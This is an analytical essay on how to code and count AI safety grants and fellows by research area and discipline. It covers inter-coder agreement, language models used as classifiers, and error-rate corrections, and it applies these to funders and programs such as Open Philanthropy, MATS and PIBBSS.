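The three grants total about $33 million. The coder can give a method for only 2 percent of that, and only by inferring it from the word "benchmarks". The background column stays "unknown" until someone looks beyond the grant records. FAR.AI's grant is 87 percent of the money, and its title names no research area, so that area stays unclear until the coder reads about FAR.AI's projects elsewhere. Outsiders don't know how the grant divides by purpose, and splitting it equally would put $14.3 million under capacity building, more than three times what the Long-Term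 Future Fund gave to AI safety in all of 2024.

Clear definitions still leave borderline cases. In 2026, MATS analysed the applications for its summer cohort to see whether different kinds of mentors valued different skills. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups 34 "streams", each a mentor or team that ranks its own applicants, into five clusters by type of research. One team, Shard, does both interpretability and oversight, so MATS put it in both clusters and counted its applicants in both pools. The cluster sizes (8, 11, 13, 1 and 2) therefore add up to 35, because Shard is counted twice.

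Counting Shard in both clusters was reasonable for MATS's question, since the team's preferences are evidence about both kinds of work. It would be a mistake when calculating shares, because the team would be counted twice. Giving half of Shard to each cluster puts interpretability at 7.5 of 34 streams, or 22 percent. That share would be 24 percent if the whole team were assigned to interpretability, and 21 percent if it were assigned to the other cluster.

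Three less conspicuous decisions could have affected the results more. Parikh's stream covers capability evaluations, control and monitoring, and MATS put it in the evaluations cluster because that category came first in the list. It put Righetti's stream, which covers biological risk, security and safeguards, in the same cluster because biological risk seemed close to evaluations. Dvijotham's stream combines evaluations with security and robustness, and MATS put it there too. Moving all three to other clusters would shrink the evaluations cluster from 32 to 24 percent of streams. Choosing the first-listed category is easy to do consistently, but the order of a list may mean nothing. MATS named all four cases, so readers who disagree can move them and recalculate.

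### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

To test whether the rules are clear enough, two people should apply them separately to the same grants. In the first British analysis, described by Carter and colleagues, each of 9,901 awards was coded twice independently and then reviewed. The funders skipped the double coding in 2009/10 and brought it back in 2014 for over 30 percent of awards. With a few hundred AI safety grants, two people can each code them all.

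The obvious measure is the percentage of grants on which the coders agree, but this can be high by luck. If nearly everything is machine learning, two people who label grants at random in those proportions will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) defines it, kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

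so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders each call 80 of 100 grants machine learning, and they agree on 80 grants:

| | Coder B: machine learning | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: machine learning** | 70 | 10 |
| **Coder A: other** | 10 | 10 |

By chance, both coders would choose "machine learning" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and "other" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

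The table shows why kappa is poor even though the percentage agreement is respectable. Each coder found 20 grants outside machine learning, but they agreed on only 10 of them. Both would report that 20 percent of grants go to other fields, and the matching totals would hide how much they disagree about which grants those are. Those grants matter most to anyone studying whether the share of other disciplines is shrinking.

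Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one category is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed on 92.6 percent of their labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked almost everything "correct". Because other labels were so rare, a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), pairs of researchers sorted 300 abstracts into biology and not biology. They agreed on 96 percent, only slightly more, but about half the sample was biology, so kappa would be around 0.92. If a scheme classes 95 percent of grants as technical, its report should therefore include the full table of agreements as well as kappa.

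Agreement should be calculated from the coders' initial labels, before they discuss any disagreements. The biology researchers had 12 initial disagreements, settled 11 by rereading the abstracts and left the last to a third colleague. Resolving disagreements this way always produces perfect agreement, so only the initial labels can show how clear the rules were. If coders keep disagreeing over the same two categories, the definitions need another sentence or the categories should merge. The coders should then test the new rules on grants they haven't seen.

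### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of grants in an afternoon, and analysts increasingly use one to do so. In both the 2018 and 2022 British analyses, software trained on earlier human coding classified about half of the awards. Manifund's Trace uses AI for most of its cause tags. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that automated coding works well for broad categories and much less well for narrow ones.

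Shahi and Hummel tested four open models on 24,911 papers that already had human labels. The best results came when the model first picked one of four broad domains, then a subject within it, then a topic within the subject. It was right 90.1 percent of the time on the domain and 80.5 percent on the subject, but only about half the time on the topic. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. However, the researchers had removed subjects and topics with fewer than 100 papers, and the dataset contained no arts or humanities, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can identify the occasional philosopher.

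Human judges also find the broad questions easier. For *BioMedJImpact* (2026), three people checked a model's labels on biomedical articles. Their agreement was higher on whether an article concerned AI (kappa above 0.8) than on its subfield (kappa above 0.6). These figures come from only 25 articles that all three checked, and they measure how clear the questions were, not how often the model was right.

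*National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an AI safety count. The researchers gave abstracts of US health grants to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether each concerned blood clots in the veins. Two people coded the 163 grants from 2015 by the same written criteria and reached a kappa of 0.95 with each other. With the model included, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, was 0.71. The researchers call this good agreement. But a Fleiss' kappa for three coders is roughly the average of the three pairs, and the human pair scored 0.95, so the model's agreement with each person must have been nearer 0.6. The human score shows that the criteria were clear, so the model was applying them differently.

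A newer model did better on a harder task. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to label research ideas on separate axes, including method. The model's average kappa with two of the researchers was 0.81 for method and 0.84 for the kind of opportunity an idea pursued. These figures may be a little high, since the researchers audited the model's labels on the same 150 papers they had used to adjust the categories. People are more likely to accept a plausible label they are shown than to choose it unprompted.

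Having one model check another is a poor substitute for human coders. Models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. In the bioassay study, seven models agreed with one another at a kappa above 0.9 on the larger set of records, but that may not mean their labels were correct. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports a gap between the two kinds of agreement. Models sorted statements from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, and they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52. When a human chose the subject area of a statement without seeing the models' labels, the choice matched theirs in 43 to 50 percent of cases.

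Running the same model again is an even weaker check. Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, had four people enter 15 abstracts into ChatGPT from separate accounts and got largely the same answers each time. That shows consistency, but a coder who misunderstands a category the same way each time is also consistent. Their main result was that raters preferred ChatGPT's descriptions of grants to those by human coders. This result is about the quality of written summaries and does not carry over to choosing a category. Longer descriptions also tended to score somewhat higher.

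Errors that lean in one direction do more damage than random ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) compared ChatGPT with human coders on summaries of legal cases and found that it chose "Law and Crime" too often. The researchers had to tell it to use that category only when no other clearly applied. In some of the other disagreements, they thought the model's label was reasonable and the human one odd, so human labels can also be wrong. An AI safety coder could similarly overuse "machine learning", since nearly every abstract mentions a model. The coder might put a governance project on licensing rules for large models in that category because of its vocabulary. To prevent this kind of error, the study of education awards used a prompt instructing the model to classify each proposal by its primary intellectual purpose, not by isolated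 terms.

It is good practice to treat the model's first attempt as a draft. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026), a model picked out the health projects that really used AI and then labelled them. Investigators reviewed the results, refined the rules and ran the analysis again. Coute and colleagues published the model's version, the date of access and the settings. Nobody can repeat the coding without those details, and the company that provides the model may withdraw it within a year or two.

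### Correcting for known error rates

An imperfect coder can still produce an accurate total if the analyst knows how often it makes mistakes. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration found automated coding broadly comparable with manual coding nationally, but warned that more specific comparisons may need an adjustment. One standard adjustment comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

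It needs two numbers, which the analyst gets by having people check a sample of the model's labels. For governance grants, *sensitivity* is the share of true governance grants that the model labels as governance. *Specificity* is the share of all other grants that it correctly keeps out. The share that the model reports is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share),

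and rearranging this gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the model has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity and puts 20 percent of grants under governance, the true share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6 percent.

The same error rates distort the count of a rare category much more. Suppose only 5 percent of 1,000 grants are for governance. The model correctly labels 45 of those 50 but also labels about 48 of the other 950 as governance. Its governance share is then about 9 percent, nearly double the true share, and over half of the grants it labels as governance are mislabeled. Philosophy, biology and the social sciences are likely to be rare categories in AI safety, so raw counts from a model could make the field look more varied than it is.

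Constant error rates also make changes look smaller. With this model's labels, a true fall from 20 to 5 percent would look like a fall from 22 to about 9 percent. If the analyst switches to a different model halfway through the series, the error rates change, and some of the apparent trend may come from the switch.

How the checkers choose their sample determines which correction they can use. The biology researchers checked 150 abstracts that the model had labelled biology and 150 that it had labelled not biology, without knowing which label each had received. The model was right about 95 percent of the first group and 89 percent of the second. These rates start from the model's label, whereas sensitivity and specificity start from the true one, so putting them into the formula above would give a wrong answer. They allow a simpler calculation. If such a model labelled 20 percent of a collection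 as biology, the true share would be 0.95 × 20 percent plus 0.11 × 80 percent, or about 28 percent. But both rates depend on how much biology the collection contains, so the analyst has to check a new sample for each year or each funder.

Both corrections are only as reliable as the checks they are based on. If people checked the model on only 100 grants outside governance, a measured specificity of 95 percent would have a margin of about four points either way. With sensitivity fixed at 90 percent, the corrected figure of 17.6 percent could then be anywhere from about 13 to 22 percent. When a category is very rare, the formula can give a negative share, which means false alarms alone could account for everything the model put in that category.

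All of this arithmetic counts each grant equally, whatever its size. Mislabeling FAR.AI's grant would move 42 times as much money to the wrong category as mislabeling Kang's. To measure shares of money, people should therefore code the largest grants themselves and apply the correction only to the smaller grants that the model codes.

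## What coded grants have shown

Published codings of AI safety grants mostly classify them by research area, and none records the researchers' disciplinary backgrounds. They can therefore show that money moved from one problem to another, such as from interpretability to evaluations, but not that it moved from philosophers to engineers. They are still relevant to the dispute over outside disciplines because people often cite them as if they had measured researchers' backgrounds.

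### Organisations' budgets, 2014 to 2017

In an early count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) used organisations' budgets rather than grants to total spending on reducing existential risk from machine superintelligence. He sorted the work by field using the organisations' websites and the abstracts of Future of Life Institute grants. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the relevant share from their projects.

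| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M |
| 2015 | $3.28M |
| 2016 | $6.56M |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5M |

In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI safety work, in roughly equal parts, and neither did machine learning as most people now think of it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied macrostrategy, meaning broad questions about humanity's long-run future. MIRI had a technical agenda that placed little emphasis on deep learning.

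By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programs, and some were doing work that was new to the field, such as ethics research and outreach. But the balance had shifted towards technical research. Total spending doubled that year, while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 percent. At those rates, a strategy share of 40 percent would fall to 24 percent in a year without anyone cutting a strategy budget. Farquhar thought the shift was probably because nobody had built a clear route into non-technical work.

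Some of the growth in technical spending came only from higher salaries. Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. Several researchers had moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and he noted that such a move could raise a person's cost in his figures about tenfold, even though the person might be doing much the same research.

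He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for reasons other than AI safety, so the figures describe a small community that thought of itself as working on AI safety. The totals are so low that one large university grant could have changed every share.

### Barnes's coding of Open Philanthropy

In October 2024 Barnes published a coding of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, based mostly on their titles. He found $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, and 68 percent of that was for evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models). That is about $19 million for evaluations and $9 million for everything else. He then compared the money for everything else with earlier years:

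| Year | Technical grants outside evaluations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1M | |
| 2023 | $43.4M | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8M | −75% |

The 2024 figure extrapolates from $9 million in ten months to a full year. This is reasonable if the funder had published all its grants from those ten months. A grantmaker replied that some were still unpublished, which made 2024 look too low, and also defended evaluations as a good use of the money. Another reader pointed out that field-building money was in a different category of the database, which Barnes had not coded.

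Unpublished grants outside evaluations would have to total $32.6 million, about three times Barnes's projection, to bring 2024 up to the 2023 level. A handful of large grants could supply that much. The 68 percent share for evaluations would take less to change, since about $10 million of unpublished grants for other technical work would have lowered it to 50 percent.

A later count suggests that the missing grants did not fill the gap. In July 2025, when most 2024 grants had had time to appear, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, close to Barnes's $10.8 million. The match is only rough support, because "alignment and oversight" is probably narrower than "everything except evaluations", which would also include work on making models robust.

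### What titles hide

Coding by title may also have inflated the share for evaluations, because a benchmark grant usually has "benchmark" in its title, while other technical grants often have titles that could mean anything. The page of 25 grants from Open Philanthropy discussed earlier, worth $27.9 million, is a convenient test. Leaving out policy, training, research on AI trends and general support, its technical grants divide as follows:

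| What the title reveals | Grants with amounts | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks or measures of capabilities | 4 | $0.81M |
| Another technical topic | 1 | $0.62M |
| No technical topic | 5 | $3.94M |

Evaluations receive 15 percent of this money if the total includes the five grants in the last row, and 57 percent if it excludes them. Those five have uninformative titles, such as "Operating Expenses", "AI Safety Research" and "InterACT Lab". A coder who knows the recipients can still classify some of these grants, and Barnes may have done so. But a coder who drops every unclear grant will overstate evaluations' share.

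Fuller descriptions of grants can reveal disciplines that their titles don't. A $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus is titled "Operating Expenses", but according to Open Philanthropy, Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how training data and a model's architecture determine the way it generalises. Singular learning theory comes from mathematical statistics.

Funders' records show even less about regranted money. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a program that uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support researchers nominated by experts. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any human. A coder would find the money for FAR.AI in Open Philanthropy's records, but not Tomlin's project.

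### From $28 million to $168 million

Barnes counted $28 million in 2024 grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which says it committed $168 million that year. Barnes's figure is lower partly because it covers only about ten months. At the same pace, a full year would come to roughly $34 million. He also counted only technical research, whereas the funder's figure includes security and field-building, and presumably grants that were still unpublished in October. McAleese's figure for the same funder and year, $63.6 million, falls between the two because he counted more kinds of work than Barnes but relied on public records.

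Nobody outside the funder can say how much of the remaining $134 million or so each explanation accounts for. But Barnes had coded only about a sixth of the $168 million total. The $19 million for evaluations was 68 percent of the money he coded and 11 percent of the total. People arguing about whether evaluations crowded out other work will quote whichever percentage supports their side.

Some of his conclusions still hold. Published technical grants outside evaluations fell by 30 percent between 2022 and 2023, and late publication can hardly explain that, because both years were well in the past when he counted. Evaluations also received most of the technical funding that Open Philanthropy had published for 2024 by October. The size of the 2024 fall is much less certain, though Transformer's count suggests it was large.

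Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety is growing, so the fall is not a retreat from the field. It committed $351 million across technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, more than double the year before, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

A shift towards evaluations also doesn't mean a shift towards machine-learning specialists. Interpretability and robustness, which would be among the areas that declined in Barnes's figures, are mostly experimental machine learning, while evaluations sometimes need people from other fields. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list includes two small grants to SecureBio, one of them for a dashboard of AI systems' biological capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, from calls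 that covered biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the evaluation of AI agents. One of the grants pays the California Institute of Technology to detect dangerous proteins that mimic natural ones. If money moved from interpretability to work like this, the field could end up with more biologists.

### A sample of US government awards

The Federation of American Scientists studied a much larger funder, the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation. To find AI awards for 2018 to 2022, its analysts searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They kept the search deliberately broad, which returned about 1,000 awards a year. They then sampled 100 from each year and removed irrelevant awards only during coding. This approach works well for a large database because coders can discard irrelevant awards but never see those the search missed.

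The trustworthy-AI share of 10 to 15 percent, mentioned earlier, was made up of several research areas:

| Research area | Approximate share of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 6% |
| Interpretability | 2% |
| Fairness | 2% |
| Privacy | under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |

The overall share showed no clear trend over the five years, even though government strategy documents increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI. The foundation spent about $20 million a year on programs devoted to the subject, out of nearly $800 million on AI research. By reading abstracts, the coders found far more trustworthy-AI research than an analyst would have found from program names alone.

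The figures for individual areas are imprecise because fewer than 100 awards remained after the analysts removed irrelevant ones, so a 2 percent share represents at most two awards. If 6 of 100 sampled awards concern robustness, the share in the full collection could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent because of sampling error alone. The only clear change is the growth in privacy research, though the report's figures for it differ. Privacy's share rises from 0.1 to about 5 percent in the summary and from under 1 to over 6 percent in the findings.

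The analysts published their label for every award, so readers can check them, but they reported no measure of agreement between coders, such as Cohen's kappa. They also warned that the sorting depended heavily on individual judgement. A more basic limit for measuring disciplinary mix is that all the awards came from the computing directorate, so the sample would miss a psychologist whose AI work another part of the foundation funded.

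### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them in five months, more than the total of all the technical grants Barnes had found for 2024. That spending alone could have changed the funding pattern he had described. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025) called the request for proposals partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding. Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest, and the deadline was 15 April.

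Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas. It starred its favourites, including "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", and used a dagger for areas where it would set a high bar. Such a list gives people coding grants the funder's own categories and preferences before any money has been awarded. But the awards depend on who applied as well as on what the funder wanted.

There seems to be no public list of the awards, but some can be identified from their grant descriptions. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, records $1.1 million for Redwood Research and states that the money came through a request for proposals on technical AI safety. Searching grant descriptions for that sentence would probably find others. The search would miss many, though, because the funder stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, when it would have been making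 many of these awards.

Even the Redwood grant is hard to code, because it pays for collaborations with outside researchers on technical AI safety projects, which could fall under any of the 21 areas. It is also less than 3 percent of the planned $40 million. The funder has not published a list of grants, and until it does, public records cannot show which areas the call favoured in practice.

### Schmidt Sciences

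Schmidt Sciences is easier to study because it publishes project titles. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) reports a first cohort of 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists their titles and 20 more from a later call on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer.

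The coding of the first cohort also depends heavily on what the coder reads. Ten of the 27 titles (37 percent) mention tests, benchmarks, evaluation, scoring or measurement. But the program aimed to develop methods for "testing and evaluating large language models", so a coder who went by that aim could put all 27 under evaluations.

None of the 47 titles mentions law or policy, but several use ideas from psychology. One project investigates "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models, a term for the finding that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Another concerns motivated reasoning, and a third applies measurement theory to the design of benchmarks. These projects are about AI systems, so a borrowed term is not enough reason to code them as psychology.

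Some of the researchers, however, come from psychology. The first cohort, as listed by the grant search site Granted AI, includes Thomas Costello, a psychologist then at American University, and two computer science professors, Daniel Kang and Bo Li (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li*). Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* gives each person's name and program but not their field, so a count by background would require looking up every name.

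### The UK's alignment awards

The UK's Alignment Project aimed to recruit from many disciplines. By February 2026 it had received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and chosen 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute says the projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but does not give the number of projects in each.

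It describes three projects in detail. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make its results easier to predict.

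The institute chose these three to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they are weak evidence about the other 57. The award reported by the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen may be more ordinary. It pays five researchers to work full time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. Two of the three lead researchers, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, also appear on Schmidt Sciences' list of awardees, so adding the two programs' headcounts would count both twice.

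The £27 million is also a poor basis for a trend. In February the institute expected to open another round in the summer, but AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. If none follows, a chart by award year could show British money for economists and mathematicians in one year and none the next. The government's largest relevant program is a separate one, the Safeguarded AI project of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder. Transformer puts it at £59 million, over twice as much.

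### A worked coding of 20 awards

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* has the best British list for a worked example. It gives the titles, leaders and organisations of 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the hospitals, markets and other systems in which people use AI. Over 300 teams applied. The grants were worth up to £200,000 each, and so at most £4 million in total, but the institute does not give individual amounts, so a coder can count the projects but not the money each received.

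The first step is to choose categories. The seven focus areas described in the institute's announcement fit this list better than the model scheme in the previous section, which would put most of the projects under "other". The announcement does not assign projects to these areas.

The second step is to match each title to the closest description. The table gives the surname of each project's first named leader, so anyone who disagrees with a match can reassign the project and recalculate.

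| Focus area | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, finance, law and other high-stakes uses | Serb, Macrae, Shuaib, Keers, Thomson, Lu | 30% |
| Workers and AI at work | Sheil, Bentley, Neff | 15% |
| Securing AI infrastructure | Bibi, Kogias, Zaidi | 15% |
| Misinformation | Babuta, Bronstein | 10% |
| Privacy | McGill, Ehsan | 10% |
| Interaction between AI agents | Miceli-Barone, Du | 10% |
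| Safer AI decisions | Hawes | 5% |
| Unclear | Liza | 5% |

Three of these assignments are open to argument. The title of Zaidi's project, on cooperation among AI agents in telecommunications, suggests agent interaction, but the project is under infrastructure because the institute mentions telecom networks there. Macrae's project, on learning from AI safety incidents across industries, is under high-stakes uses because the institute includes responding to failures in that area. The phrase "Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation" in Liza's title could mean several things. The institute lists education among its high-stakes uses and no other title concerns education, so the project may belong there, but this is a guess.

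How AI safety is defined matters more than any of these. McAleese left out privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs when he added up AI safety funding. Applying his rule here could remove the seven of the 20 projects that are about workers, misinformation or privacy.

The third step is to code the recipients' departments, but the list has little information about them. Three projects are led from outside universities, by the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and a company called Newtons Tree. Only two of the other 17 are listed with a department or similar unit. One includes a researcher from the University of Sussex Business School, and the other involves a Centre for Legal Technology. The remaining 15 are listed with only the names of universities, companies or institutes.

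Some of the leaders are well known enough that their disciplines can be identified, which fills part of the gap. Gina Neff is a sociologist, and Carl Macrae works on organisational behaviour at Nottingham's business school. Jack Stilgoe, who is on Ehsan's team, is in the department of science and technology studies at University College London. Ruth Chang, who works with the roboticist Nick Hawes, is a philosopher in Oxford's law faculty.

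The last step is to decide whose department counts when a project has several leaders:

| Rule | Projects with someone from outside computing and engineering |
|---|---|
| Any leader, using only the units named in the list | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Any leader, adding the four people above | at least 6 of 20 (30%) |
| First-named leader only, adding the four people above | at least 2 of 20 (10%) |

The last two rows use the same information but differ by a factor of three. Computer scientists and engineers on this list often share a project with someone from law, business or the social sciences, and recording only the first leader misses most of those partnerships. Both figures are minimums, since looking up the other leaders could add projects but not remove any.

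Even a complete list of departments would only approximate people's backgrounds. A count by department, for example, would put Chang, a philosopher, under law.

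## Counting trainees from program reports

Grant records lack information on what people studied, but training programs collect it through applicants' CVs. The programs publish little of it. Reports on AI safety fellowships usually describe fellows' research and often give their level of degree, but rarely the subject of the degree. Anyone who wants to count fellows by background usually has to start from a list of names.

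### PIBBSS's count for 2022

The most useful published count by background covers only 20 people. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS gave approximate numbers for the fields in which its fellows had "relevant backgrounds":

| Field | Fellows (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formal philosophy and philosophy of science | 5 | 25% |
| Complex systems, network theory, physics and biophysics | 4 | 20% |
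| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 | 20% |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics and other biology | 3 | 15% |
| Economics | 2 | 10% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5% |
| Computational social science | 1 | 5% |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** |

Each fellow accounts for five percentage points, and some could fit in more than one group. For example, PIBBSS put biophysics with physics. Counting one biophysicist under biology instead would raise biology's share from 15 to 20 percent and lower physics's share from 20 to 15 percent.

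The word "relevant" is a bigger problem. The table lists no fellow under computer science or machine learning. That may be accurate, since PIBBSS was looking for people from other fields, but PIBBSS would also have had good reason to list someone with degrees in both neuroscience and computer science under neuroscience. The table is therefore better evidence of which outside fields PIBBSS drew on than of how much machine learning its fellows already knew. Some fellows lacked the technical knowledge their projects needed, which suggests that second degrees in computer science were uncommon.

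PIBBSS also described its applicants. It thought it had been particularly good at attracting people from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and acceptable at attracting biologists and computational social scientists. It had done badly with legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, which it called a missed opportunity. Because it didn't give the number of applicants from each field, outsiders can't compare admission rates across fields.

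Even so, the table is detailed enough to calculate a measure of diversity such as the effective number of fields, which is the number of equally large fields that would be as diverse as the observed mix. The reviews of the next two fellowships have no such table.

### What names and projects reveal

Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, listed its 18 fellows by project but did not count them by background. They said they had had more success in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory than in fields that study social systems. The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or was already a postdoc, and fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the 2022 group.

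A coder can infer some trainees' backgrounds from their project descriptions. Matthew Lutz looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models, and his description mentions his earlier research on predatory army ants. Gabriel Weil wrote about using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and a coder would be right to guess from this that he was a lawyer. But guessing from the topic would have failed in 2024 for Matthew Clarke, the cancer researcher whose project was on interpretability.

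The PIBBSS review of 2024 names all twelve fellows and the projects they worked on. A reader can recover the following without looking anyone up:

| Information | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Name | 12 of 12 |
| Research topic | 11 of 12 |
| Earlier field or profession | 3 of 12 at most |

The twelfth fellow, Shaun Raviv, had no research topic because he spent the summer learning about AI safety to prepare to write journalism about it. He is one of the three fellows whose profession a reader can infer. The others are Clarke, whom PIBBSS describes as moving from biomedical research, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. PIBBSS does not name Liokumovich's department, though his project was mathematical.

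Looking up the other nine would probably take an afternoon, and finding that Liokumovich is a mathematician would take seconds. But comparing the result with the 2022 table would mix two coding schemes, because PIBBSS chose the categories for 2022 and an outsider would have chosen those for 2024. Coding all 50 fellows from 2022 to 2024 by one rule, such as the subject of the highest degree completed before the fellowship, instead of using PIBBSS's own count would avoid this problem.

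Online searches can't identify the applicants PIBBSS rejected, because their names are private. PIBBSS may already have better figures. Nora and Dusan based their review on a longer internal report, and PIBBSS offers the full version of its 2024 report to funders. An analyst should probably write to PIBBSS before searching online.

The project lists are more useful for checking PIBBSS's claim that its 2024 fellows worked more with present-day machine-learning systems than its 2023 fellows did. Going by the descriptions, six of the 12 fellows in 2024, or 50 percent, studied language models (Martinez Suñé, Vallinder, Sosis, McLean, Bauer and Clarke). In 2023, at least five of 18, or 28 percent, did (Angelou, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz, Mainali and Modak).

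Some other 2023 projects could arguably be counted too, such as Erin Cooper's on when a user can justifiably trust an AI system. Adding three of them would raise the 2023 share to 44 percent and leave very little increase. PIBBSS was probably right about the direction, but the size of the change is uncertain, and in a cohort of twelve it could come from two or three admissions decisions. The rise also gives no information about the fellows' backgrounds.

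### Research areas at MATS

MATS is several times larger than PIBBSS and has published more about its fellows' research areas. For the summer 2023 cohort of 60, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, reported that a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a model. Figures for the next cohort, and the plan for the one after it, cover three areas:

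| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, final projects | about 20% (mechanistic only) | about 33% | not given | not given |
| Winter 2023–24, fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Summer 2024, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% | 21% |

Interpretability appears to jump from 20 to 44 percent in half a year partly because the earlier figure covers only mechanistic interpretability. The earlier figure also counts projects that "involved" a subject, and one project could involve two.

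A similar problem arises within the winter cohort. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 52 percent of its presentations "featured" interpretability, compared with interpretability's 44 percent share of the research. Both figures may be correct, because a talk can feature interpretability while being mainly about something else. But an analyst who compared 52 percent for winter with 35 percent for summer would report a planned fall of 17 points instead of nine.

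MATS did intend to reduce interpretability's dominance, as the last column shows. Interpretability's share would fall by nine percentage points and evaluations' by one, while oversight and control would gain ten. Everything else, including mathematical theory and governance, would stay at a combined 21 percent. All three named areas consist largely of experiments on machine-learning models, so the plan mostly changed which experiments fellows would run. It is weak evidence that MATS was becoming either more or less open to other disciplines in 2024.

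According to MATS, the summer 2024 program grew to about 90 fellows. At the planned 35 percent, about 32 of them would have worked on interpretability, up from 28 the winter before. Oversight and control would have grown much faster, from about 11 fellows to 24. It is hard to check whether the plan worked out, because the MATS page on that summer and MATS's *Winter 2024* page both list the main research areas but give no shares.

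#### Counting mentors instead of fellows

One MATS mentor counted the mentors working on interpretability, defined fairly narrowly to exclude those whose projects seemed closer to the general science of deep learning. The share fell from about 8 of 23 mentors (35 percent) in winter 2023–24 to 11 of 39 (28 percent) in summer 2024.

These shares are lower than those for fellows, partly because the definition is narrower and partly because mentors take different numbers of fellows. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was 4 percent of the mentors in the winter cohort but had ten of the 63 fellows, or 16 percent. Counting fellows is therefore a better way to measure what newcomers are learning.

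Even the number of mentors is uncertain. Rocket and colleagues put it at 20 early in their report on the winter program and at 23 later. If the total was 20, the eight interpretability mentors would be 40 percent of it, and the drop from winter to summer would be 12 percentage points instead of seven.

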